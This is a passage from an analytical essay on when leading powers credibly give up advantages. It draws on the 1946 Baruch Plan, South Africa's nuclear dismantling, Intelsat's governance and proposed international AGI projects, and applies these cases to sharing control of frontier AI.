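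For an AI lead, these advantages depend on holding the first renewal vote early. If the first expiry date came after one year instead of ten, the leader would probably still need foreign chips and cooperation, so it would have some reason to respect a refusal to renew. Other countries would also see how the leader behaves at a deadline while they could still respond.

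## Nuclear weapons: the American offer of 1946 and South Africa's dismantling

Roman dictators and American surveillance agencies held legal powers, which can be set to expire on a given date. In 1946 the United States offered to give up a physical advantage, its atomic bombs, when no other country had any. The offer is probably the closest historical match to a leading AI power's promise to step back, but it led to no agreement. South Africa, whose nuclear weapons gave it a lead only over its neighbours, later dismantled them, though it hadn't promised anyone that it would.

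### What Baruch offered

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate over atomic energy at the new United Nations. Baruch presented the American plan there on 14 June 1946 (full speech in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. It would take charge of the world's uranium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. It would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, presumably so that no country could seize them all.

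Giving one body all the dangerous work would have made cheating easier to spot. Inspectors wouldn't have had to work out whether a country's uranium plant was making fuel or explosives, because any such plant would have been illegal. Baruch also wanted the Authority to know more about atomic energy than any government did, so the American lead would have passed to the Authority instead of disappearing.

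The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto these penalties. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

The United States would hand over information and facilities in stages, but it would keep making bombs until countries had agreed on an adequate control system, set up punishments and got the system working effectively. It would then stop production and dispose of the bombs it had. The offer set no date for this. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to specify the stages, but the American contribution would also depend on Congress and on the control system "becoming fully effective, as we finally work it out". He openly explained that a country "must have more than words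 to reassure it" before giving up winning weapons.

The sequence of stages came from an American government report published that March, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to an extract published by the Nuclear Museum, the United States wouldn't have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the new agency started work. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes the argument behind this. The scientists and businessmen who drafted the report didn't want to write about stages at all, because doing so would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but the officials supervising them insisted. Vannevar Bush, who had run American science during the war, pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted to know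 where Americans would stand if someone "doublecrossed them".

The arsenal the Americans were protecting was tiny. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled by Gartner in a statistical handbook, gives higher ones.

| Year | Bombs, official figures | Bombs, Gartner's series |
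|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

On either count, the United States built most of these bombs after making its offer. If the Authority had taken two years to start working, the Soviet Union would have been opening its mines and factories to foreigners while the American stockpile that threatened it grew from 9 bombs to 50, by the official count.

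### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft treaty (available in English at the Marxists Internet Archive). Every signatory would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. Each would have three months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its stocks, and six months to pass a law punishing violators. The draft did not provide for inspections. Gromyko proposed a committee to study ways of ensuring compliance, and he rejected any weakening of the veto.

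To Washington, this looked like a request to disarm on trust. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on documents from Stalin's files. Everyone knew that the United States had bombs to destroy, but without inspectors nobody could have confirmed that the Soviet programme had stopped.

Gromyko's terms were less one-sided than they looked, however. Destroying the bombs would have removed the immediate threat, but the United States would still have been well ahead in any race to rearm, because it would have kept its engineers and their knowledge, and probably its plants. Replacing nine bombs would have taken over a year at the 1946 rate of seven a year, and less than three months at the 1948 rate of 43.

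In June 1947 the Soviet Union added a proposal for inspections. An international commission would visit declared mines and plants periodically and carry out special inspections if it suspected a violation. It could then recommend penalties to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would still have its veto. Wu quotes an American description of these proposals as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". That seems a little unfair given the special inspections, but the Soviet text didn't explain how inspectors would find undeclared plants.

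### Who goes first

The United States relied on its bombs for protection, and the Soviet Union relied on secrecy and its veto. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to give up its protection first, and Gromyko wanted the United States to. Whichever country went first would have been exposed until the other followed, and the other might then have preferred not to. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, and it would have arisen even if both governments had sincerely wanted a deal.

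Suppose a completed exchange is worth 30 to each country, and a country that gives up its protection and gets nothing in return loses 100. Let d be the chance that the other country fails to deliver. Going first is worthwhile only if

30(1 − d) > 100d,

which means d must be below about 23%. It is hard to imagine either government being that trusting in 1946.

Dividing the exchange into ten equal parts helps because the country that goes first then risks only 10 before it sees whether the other responds. If a cheat would reveal itself at the first step, and both countries would otherwise complete the exchange, going first is worthwhile as long as d is below 75%. A patient cheat could still wait until near the end, when it has less to lose by stopping, but by then it would have given up most of its own protection.

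The Soviet Union could not easily give up its secrecy in stages. The United States could destroy its bombs one at a time, but a government that had let foreigners survey its uranium mines and factories couldn't take back what they had learned. In a war, the survey would also have served as a list of targets. Allowing it was rather like giving up the mountain pass in Powell's example, a single concession large enough to shift the balance of power, and the American plan required it at the start. The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated control over raw materials as "an essential prerequisite for all further progress".

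An obvious compromise was for the United States to stop production when the uranium survey began. It would still have had nine bombs to offset the Soviet armies, and the Soviet Union would have received something visible in return for opening its territory. Baruch did not offer this in his speech. The Soviet Union later proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. But dismantling a bomb takes days and building a worldwide inspectorate takes years, so one side would still have had to wait for the other.

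The UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from the Australian delegation records that the United States pressed for a vote after lunch, although Poland had been suggesting ways to reach unanimity. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote changed nothing. But it helps explain why the Soviet government wanted to keep its veto, because without one a similar majority could have decided whether to punish the Soviet Union.

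Abolishing the veto would have done much less to hold the Americans to their own promise. If they had kept their bombs after the final stage, other countries could lawfully have voted for penalties, but would then have had to impose them on the only nuclear power. The vote would therefore have done little to raise P in the inequality S ≥ K − P. A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1949, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential".

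The order of steps may not have been the real obstacle. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up the American ones. The Wilson Center's documents show Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, taking great care over the wording of their proposals. They may have wanted an agreement, or only to look reasonable. A low-risk American concession at the start could have helped show which it was, because the Soviets would have found it harder to excuse a refusal to reciprocate. Without one, each government could blame the order that the other insisted on.

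The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the United States never had to decide whether to keep Baruch's promise.

### The promise to Britain

The United States did have to decide whether to keep an atomic promise to its closest ally. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate on the bomb during the war, and British scientists joined the American project. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and initialled a secret memorandum. It provided that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The text is enclosed with a note from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

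The same memorandum rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb with the aim of reaching an international agreement on controlling it. Nobody had a bomb yet, so by Forethought's reasoning this was a good time to seek such an agreement.

Roosevelt died the following April. American officials then found that they had no authenticated copy of the memorandum, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent a photograph of it with a trusted officer. In July British voters removed Churchill from office, so within a year of making the promise, neither man was in power.

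Truman gradually backed away from nuclear cooperation with Britain. Wu recounts that in November 1945 Truman agreed in principle to "full and effective cooperation" with the British. When they asked for more in April 1946, he replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information, not help building production plants. One reason was that the UN Charter didn't allow the arrangement to stay secret, and the United States was about to begin public negotiations over international control.

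Congress then made most of the promised collaboration illegal. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, did so through several provisions:

- It banned any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.
- It stopped the new American atomic agency from giving bomb material to any foreign government.
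- It made exceptions only for treaties that the Senate approved and for later agreements that Congress approved. Roosevelt's memorandum was neither.
- It allowed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who disclosed secret atomic data in order to give a foreign nation an advantage.

An official who tried to honour Roosevelt's promise could therefore have gone to prison for it. Most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. He may have said this partly out of politeness, since Congress was determined to protect atomic secrets, and Truman, who did know about the agreement, had already narrowed it. But secrecy certainly weakened Britain's position, because Britain could hardly lobby Congress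 to respect an agreement it had never heard of.

This is an awkward form of the type shift problem, because Britain had to worry about both who would succeed Roosevelt and a branch of government that hadn't been party to the deal. It had little leverage over either, because its scientists had made their contribution during the war, while most of what the Americans had promised in return was to come later. Britain went on to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that lends its engineers or chip factories to an American AI project in return for a president's private assurance of access would be in much the same position. It would do better to insist on a public agreement approved by Congress, and to receive part of its share while the project still needs its help.

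The Act made its ban on exchanging secret atomic data temporary. Congress began to allow limited sharing in 1951 and went much further in 1958, but after 80 years the U.S. Code still bans such exchanges, apart from authorised exceptions, "until" an international arrangement has established effective safeguards.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa is the only one that has given them up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.) President F. W. de Klerk explained South Africa's programme to parliament on 24 March 1993 (de Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). The government had decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent, when it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Cuban troops began arriving in Angola the following year. If the situation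 became desperate, South Africa planned to tell the United States or another major power about the bombs, hoping to persuade that country to intervene.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the UN system, published a chronology of South Africa's weapons program in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). South Africa finished its first device in 1979 and had six by November 1989, when the government decided to stop. It had also made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. On 26 February 1990, De Klerk ordered the destruction of the six devices and the unfinished seventh. Workers melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the civilian atomic energy corporation on 6 September 1991. South Africa had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, promising not to make nuclear weapons.

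De Klerk's speech was the first official admission that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The country's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1991, listed its nuclear material but didn't mention bombs, and the treaty didn't require it to. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the atomic energy corporation, said the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to an article in the France Génocide Tutsi archive. The secrecy partly backfired. Inspectors noticed a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal and concluded that South Africa had had a weapons programme, while foreign critics accused it of hiding some of the uranium. De Klerk told parliament that these suspicions were harming the country's nuclear exports.

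### Why it gave them up

De Klerk's main explanation was that the threat had gone, which fits the dates well. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola, and the Soviet bloc was collapsing by the time de Klerk took office the next year. The bombs were also of little use against the government's most serious problem, resistance to apartheid inside the country.

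Isolation gave South Africa another reason to give up its bombs. Foreign suppliers had refused to sell it nuclear fuel, and it had been absent from the IAEA's annual conference for 12 years. After it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it returned to the conference and the United States lifted nuclear sanctions. However, most of South Africa's isolation was due to apartheid, so disarming alone could not have ended it.

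The outgoing white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its likely successor, the African National Congress (ANC). De Klerk ordered their destruction 15 days after Nelson Mandela left prison. Officials destroyed the programme's documents in one week in March 1993, finishing the day before de Klerk's speech and 13 months before the election that brought the ANC to power.

This evidence is mostly about timing, and some of it suggests the opposite. The government stopped production in November 1989, before it had legalised the ANC. Destroying blueprints also makes sense for any country that wants to stop others from copying its bombs. Above all, the government kept the uranium. Kelley (2020), a former IAEA inspector, puts the declared stock of weapon-grade uranium at hundreds of kilograms, and de Klerk called the material and the enrichment technology an important asset. A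 government determined to leave its successor without a route to the bomb would presumably have diluted or sold the uranium. The end of the threat seems the best single explanation, though isolation also seems to have contributed, and fear of the ANC may have affected how quickly and thoroughly officials acted.

If that fear did matter, the type shift problem can sometimes make a leader more willing to give up an advantage. A leader who expects to lose power at home may prefer destroying the advantage to leaving it to a successor. But white rule in South Africa was ending for good, while an American party that loses an election usually expects to return to power within a few years, so it has more reason to keep an AI lead intact.

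### How inspectors rebuilt the past

The IAEA had to establish that South Africa's declaration was complete as well as accurate. Inspectors could weigh the uranium they were shown, but weighing it could not reveal whether South Africa had hidden enough for a bomb. They therefore worked out how much uranium the country could have produced since the 1970s.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, which is the part a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a richer product and a depleted waste. The uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere, so

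F·f = P·p + W·w + losses,

where F, P and W are the weights of the feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. If the inspectors know everything else in the equation, they can calculate P and compare it with what the country has declared.

A small error in estimating how much uranium-235 is left in an enrichment plant's waste could hide enough material for a bomb. Suppose a plant that loses no uranium has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a product that is 90% uranium-235. It has made about 458 kg if its waste contains 0.30% uranium-235, and about 514 kg if the waste contains 0.25%. The difference is about 55 kg, and NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each South African device used 50–60 kg.

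The IAEA's first calculations showed discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. Its inspectors went through thousands of operating records from the plant that had made the uranium for the bombs, including records of shutdowns and chemical losses specific to its process. By September 1993 the discrepancy at that plant was within the normal range of uncertainty. A separate estimate of how much the plant could have produced also matched South Africa's declaration.

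The weapons were harder to check because South Africa had taken them apart without foreign witnesses and destroyed most of the documents. Inspectors matched the serial numbers of surviving parts against log books, and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. No records existed of how workers had dismantled the non-nuclear parts of the first device. Even so, Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, judged that tracing the nuclear material was complicated but well within the agency's abilities.

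Some outsiders weren't convinced at first. In Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, the American expert Gary Milhollin estimated that six bombs would need 150 kg of enriched uranium, or 25 kg each, which left another 250 kg unexplained. But by NTI's estimate, the six devices contained 300–360 kg. A seventh core would bring the total to 350–420 kg, which covers most or all of the 400 kg Milhollin counted. The missing uranium may have been inside bombs that were cruder than he assumed.

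The IAEA confirmed the dismantling in August 1994, according to South African History Online. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. That was 19 years after inspections began, even though South Africa had opened every site the inspectors asked to see.

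### Why an AI lead would be harder to give up

South Africa had much less to lose than the United States. Its six bombs were mainly a way to get a major power's attention, and by 1990 it no longer needed that power's help. In the inequality, K was low and S was high. For the United States, K was high because its monopoly offset the Soviet armies in Europe, and P was close to zero because nobody was imposing sanctions on it for keeping that monopoly. A leading AI power would probably be in the same position as the United States, with a growing advantage that was useful for many things besides war.

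South Africa was also easier to check. Inspectors had to account for one small programme that had already ended, with the help of a government that wanted to be believed. Under the 1946 plans, inspectors would have had to rule out secret bomb factories throughout the Soviet Union, a huge and hostile country, for as long as the agreement lasted.

Checking that a country had given up an AI model would be harder still, because a copy is easy to hide. If 50 kg of uranium leaves a store, the accounts no longer balance, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Chips are more like uranium, since factories make a countable number of them and a missing one leaves a gap in the records. An agreement about who holds the chips would therefore be easier to verify than one about who holds the models.

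In both cases, giving up the weapons would not erase the knowledge of how to build them. De Klerk said in 1993 that South Africa could never build a nuclear device again (Roanoke Times, *S. Africa Once Had 6 A-Bombs*, 1993). This was an exaggeration, because the country still had the uranium and people who knew how to turn it into a bomb. It had given up only the ability to do so quickly and unnoticed, with inspectors now watching the material. Without the uranium, its engineers would have needed an enrichment plant before they could use their knowledge. The original plant began full operation in 1977 and took about two years to produce enough uranium for one device.

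An AI leader that deleted its best model could recover much faster if it kept its chips, because it could use them for ordinary business and later to train a replacement. The IAEA advised South Africa that a part counted as destroyed if, among other things, restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. A deleted model would easily meet that criterion, provided no copies survived. But building a replacement would take less time than building the original, because the researchers would already know which methods worked, and other AI systems could do much of the work. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, a replacement built after five years would need only about 3% as much as the original. Inspectors would then have to watch for ever smaller groups of chips.

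## A joint venture that diluted its leader: Intelsat and the AI project modelled on it

South Africa had to undo something it had built alone. A leader could instead build a technology jointly with other countries from the start, under rules that shrink its own share as they join or catch up. The United States did this with Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The US share fell from 61% in 1964 to 19% by 1996. William MacAskill has proposed an international AI project modelled on Intelsat.

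The American government is the leader in both cases. It acted through Comsat in the satellite case, a private company that Congress created in 1962 to set up a global network with other countries. In MacAskill's AI plan, the government would act directly.

### Why the United States took partners

The United States could have built the network alone, as Rose Hadshar and MacAskill recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025). Comsat easily raised $200 million from investors, and it had ordered its first satellite before it had any partners. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but concluded they didn't have the technology.

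The American motives were mostly political. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries. A global network also needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies allotted by an international body in which each country had one vote.

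American negotiators wanted an agreement quickly, while they could still choose the type of satellite. They expected to make promises about a later, permanent agreement in exchange for early control. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms at first and hope for better ones later.

### The interim agreement

The 1964 treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each participant a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, while fifteen others shared the rest.

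New members would reduce everyone's quota in proportion, but their combined quotas couldn't exceed 17%. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Forethought's history gives the starting figure as 60.1%, but that could have fallen to 49.9%, which doesn't fit the guaranteed majority the same history describes.

The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but a quorum required representatives with at least 8.5 percentage points of the vote besides its own. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points besides the American vote. The European participants, with 30.5 points between them, could block these decisions if they all refused, because the only other participants, Canada, Australia and Japan, had 8.5 points in total.

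For some decisions about the first global system, however, the margin dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States had insisted on bringing these three into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. With their support, it could make some of the most important choices even if a united Europe objected, so Europe could delay those choices but not prevent them.

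The treaty also included a timetable for its replacement. A report on permanent arrangements was due by 1 January 1969, followed by a conference within three months, with the aim of having a new agreement in force a year after the report. But the interim treaty would continue until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by not agreeing to a new one.

### What America gave up in 1971

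The talks took 27 months. Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Intelsat had been very much a creature of the United States and that the other members wanted to make it international. The new treaty, registered as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, three years late.

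| | Interim agreement | Permanent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American ownership | 61.0%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Its share of all use, with no majority guaranteed |
| American votes | Same as ownership | Based on use, up to 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
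| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |
| Exit | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The new ownership formula was simple. If *u* is the amount of satellite service a participant uses and *U* is the total for all participants, its share is

s = u / U.

The operating agreement, published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, measured use by the charges each participant had to pay over a six-month period. If the United States started with half of all use, and its use grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 20%, its share would fall to about 30% after ten years, even though its use would have more than doubled. The reduction would follow automatically from the accounts, so nobody would have to persuade the United States to step back each time.

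The voting rules took away the American veto. A member with 40% of the votes could still deny a proposal a two-thirds majority, but the board could pass it anyway if all but three governors agreed. To block it for certain, the United States needed three other governors on its side.

These were real concessions, and the United States made them even though it would have kept a majority if members had failed to agree. This is one of the better examples of a leader keeping a promise to reduce its own control. But stalling would have been risky, because members could leave on three months' notice, and a network meant to win friends would have failed if they had left angry.

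Keeping the promise also meant giving up fairly little. Washburn said that Comsat's managers expected American use to keep growing, but more slowly than total use, so they thought their percentage would fall anyway. In the inequality S ≥ K − P, the value of staying dominant, K, was already shrinking, and S was high because the United States would remain the largest owner of a growing business.

The United States shared control of a commercial network through Intelsat but kept out of it the most militarily useful technology, which mattered more than votes. The interim treaty's rules for sharing inventions didn't cover rockets or launches, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The permanent treaty's rules on separate systems didn't apply to satellites used solely for national security, so the Pentagon could keep its own.

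### From joint venture to private company

American negotiators originally wanted Intelsat to be the only international system. European governments wanted the option of a regional one, and won it. Countries planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat about whether it would cause "significant economic harm", but Intelsat could only make recommendations.

The United States later benefited from this weakness. By the mid-1980s it was encouraging private companies to compete with Intelsat, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The first, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988. Washburn had pointed out in 1985 that the United States could approve such systems over Intelsat's objection without facing sanctions, though it would be snubbing nearly every other member.

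Competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Its own managers thought governments made decisions too slowly, and in 1999 it announced it would become a private company. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatised. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and the old participants received shares in proportion to their investments.

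An earlier GAO report put Comsat's share at 19% in 1996. At privatisation it was 21.8%, four times the next largest share. The United States had given up its majority, but it still had the largest share and a domestic market that Intelsat needed. It used that market to influence the organisation's future, and no voting rule prevented this.

### MacAskill's version for AI

MacAskill sets out a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would build artificial general intelligence, and later superintelligence, by hiring one or more AI companies and paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

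The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. The shares would be divided as follows:

- 52% for the United States
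- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote

Members would agree not to train models using more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approved the training and could check that the model wouldn't automate AI research. To be in good standing, other countries would have to accept the limit and not attack members. In return, they would get access to some models, a share of profits, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

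This would give the project a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, at least for a time. MacAskill thinks the monopoly would let it slow down at dangerous moments, when a pause of even a few months could be very valuable. Sharing control among democracies is supposed to stop any one country from using the monopoly to dominate the world.

#### How the monopoly would end

The draft treaty is an "interim arrangement", with definitive terms due "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045", whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft doesn't specify who would convene the negotiations over the definitive terms, how countries would vote in them, or what would happen if they failed.

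Amending the treaty would require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any amendment that reduced its share. If the interim terms continued when talks failed, as Intelsat's did, it could keep its majority by refusing to agree to new ones. This arrangement was tolerable in 1971 because the American lead was fading. An AI lead might compound instead, as it does in some of Sytsma's simulations, and this seems most likely in the five years after AGI. Forethought's history acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance is growing.

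Copying Intelsat's formula wouldn't solve this, because linking votes to use reduces the leader's share only if other countries' use grows faster. If votes were split between the United States and China by computing power, the United States would get about 90% on Parrack's estimate, and more if its lead grew. A fixed schedule would be safer. If the American share fell by two percentage points a year from 52%, it would drop below half in the second year and below a third in the tenth, whatever happened to the technology. But the United States would have to accept that schedule at the start, when its consent is the hardest thing to get.

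The draft has no withdrawal clause either, which doesn't necessarily make it a stronger commitment than Intelsat's three months' notice. International law sometimes allows a country to leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, for instance if the parties evidently meant to permit it, and no court could make a dominant country stay.

### Has a member with 52% given anything up?

The United States could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority of the votes and it would have one. But major decisions would need two-thirds. These include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights.

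How much that requires depends on how votes are counted. If the threshold is a percentage of all shares, including unsold ones, the United States and the other eight founders together are just above it, with 67%. Until other countries bought in, any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. But if the threshold is a percentage of voting shares only, and companies buy the whole 23% that carries no votes, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and can make every major decision alone.

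MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard: two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree, however the votes were counted. The draft treaty text omits it. This may be an oversight in a document that MacAskill describes as rough, but without the safeguard the other founders could lose their veto. Intelsat's interim rule was better drafted, because it required a fixed margin above the largest member's vote, which that member couldn't meet alone.

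With the safeguard restored, the United States couldn't choose by itself what values the most powerful AI in the world should have, and it would put half the project's computing power on other founders' territory. Compared with a purely American project, this is power sharing, at least if the kill switches and divided model weights that MacAskill wants as protection against an American takeover work.

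In return, other members would stop competing with the United States, help pay for the project and supply it with chips first. In financial terms alone, 52% of a joint project is worth more than all of a national one if the joint project is worth at least 1.93 times as much. MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because the plan would let it "entrench its dominance".

The plan looks less like a concession from outside the group. China could buy shares, but it couldn't outvote the United States, and it would have to stop its own most advanced training in the meantime. A typical small country would receive about 0.03% of the shares from the reserved pool, and India about 0.9%. These countries would get a share of the benefits and a promise of restraint. They might still prefer the plan to an American monopoly with no partners, since Germany or Japan could object to an attack on outsiders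 if either cared enough to do so.

The allies would have the most leverage at the start. In the 1960s the United States didn't need foreign satellite technology, but today it depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips. Forethought notes that this dependence might end if the United States developed its own industry, or once it had enough chips to build AGI. The founders should therefore settle the voting rules and the schedule for reducing the American share before they deliver the chips.

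### Spreading the shares instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom suggests an alternative to a joint project: one or more companies would develop AGI, regulated by the government of the country where they operate, and people and governments worldwide would be encouraged to buy shares in them. Foreign investors would receive a share of the profits and some say in how the companies were run.

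This could start immediately, which is its main attraction. Stock markets, company law and investor protections already exist, and foreign funds already own stakes in American AI companies, whereas a new international organisation would have to write its rules during the emergency it was meant to manage. A government that seized foreigners' shares would also frighten investors in its other industries, which gives it some reason beyond AI to keep its promise to pay foreign shareholders.

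Shares protect investors much less against a dominant government than against a dishonest manager, because the host government can tax profits, restrict exports, give military orders or nationalise the company. If foreigners own 40% of an AI company and the government introduces a 75% tax on its profits, they keep all their shares, but their part of the pre-tax profits falls from 40% to 10%. The government can then spend the tax revenue on its own citizens. The United States can also stop foreigners from buying a sensitive company or force them to sell. Bostrom's design therefore faces the power shift problem, since it relies on a government still caring about its reputation with investors after AI has made it far richer than they are.

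MacAskill identifies further difficulties with regulated private development when he compares it with an international project. Several companies would probably still race one another, and governments might protect model weights from theft better than companies do. But he accepts that a single project concentrates power and may innovate less, and these are serious points in Bostrom's favour. Several companies with scattered owners would be harder for one faction to capture, unless that faction already controlled the government that regulated them.

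Wide ownership may not last, either. Intelsat became a company with shareholders worldwide in 2001, and GAO reports that its board approved a sale to a group of four private investors three years later. To prevent this in AI, governments would have to limit how many shares anyone could buy, and poor countries would need help to buy any.

### Why a leader might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a general reason to take arrangements like Intelsat seriously. The book examines what the winners of great wars did with their power in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build a lasting order. Weaker states fear being dominated or abandoned, and the winner can reassure them by accepting institutions that limit what it can do with its power. In return, they agree to cooperate.

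The winner benefits because ruling by force takes a lot of resources, and because institutions can preserve an order that favours it after its power has declined. Ikenberry thinks the bargain is more believable when the leader is a democracy, since other governments can watch its debates and lobby its officials. Institutions also become harder to replace once people have built careers, laws and businesses around them.

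An example shows when such a bargain would make sense. Suppose domination is worth 10 a year to the leader while its advantage lasts and 2 a year afterwards. Working through institutions is worth 7 a year during the advantage and 6 a year afterwards. If the advantage lasts ten years, domination is worth 120 over twenty years and institutions are worth 130. If it lasts all twenty years, domination is worth 200 and institutions 140. A leader therefore has good reason to bind itself if it expects to decline. American negotiators expected this in 1964, but a leader whose AI advantage compounds might not.

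Realist scholars doubt that institutions can do much to restrain a leading power, even in good conditions. John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Randall Schweller's 2001 review of *After Victory* argued that the United States treated its allies with restraint after 1945 more because it needed them against the Soviet Union than because institutions bound it.

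Intelsat fits both accounts. The United States gave up its majority under rules it had accepted years earlier, as Ikenberry would predict. But it also wanted allies in the Cold War and expected its share to fall, and it began backing competitors when a single network no longer suited it. To tell the theories apart, one would need to see what a leader does with institutions it no longer wants.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

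President Trump has provided several such cases. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (Executive Order 14155) and the Paris climate agreement (Executive Order 14162). In February, Executive Order 14199 gave the secretary of state 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the country had joined. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 then listed 66 bodies to leave, 31 of them in the United Nations system.

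The withdrawal was smaller than it sounds from the count. Some of the bodies on the list were minor, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and for the UN bodies "withdrawal" meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. The list did not include NATO, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about a sixth, so it can veto them. Ikenberry could say that the central institutions survived, though his critics could reply that the United States stayed in the ones where it was in charge.

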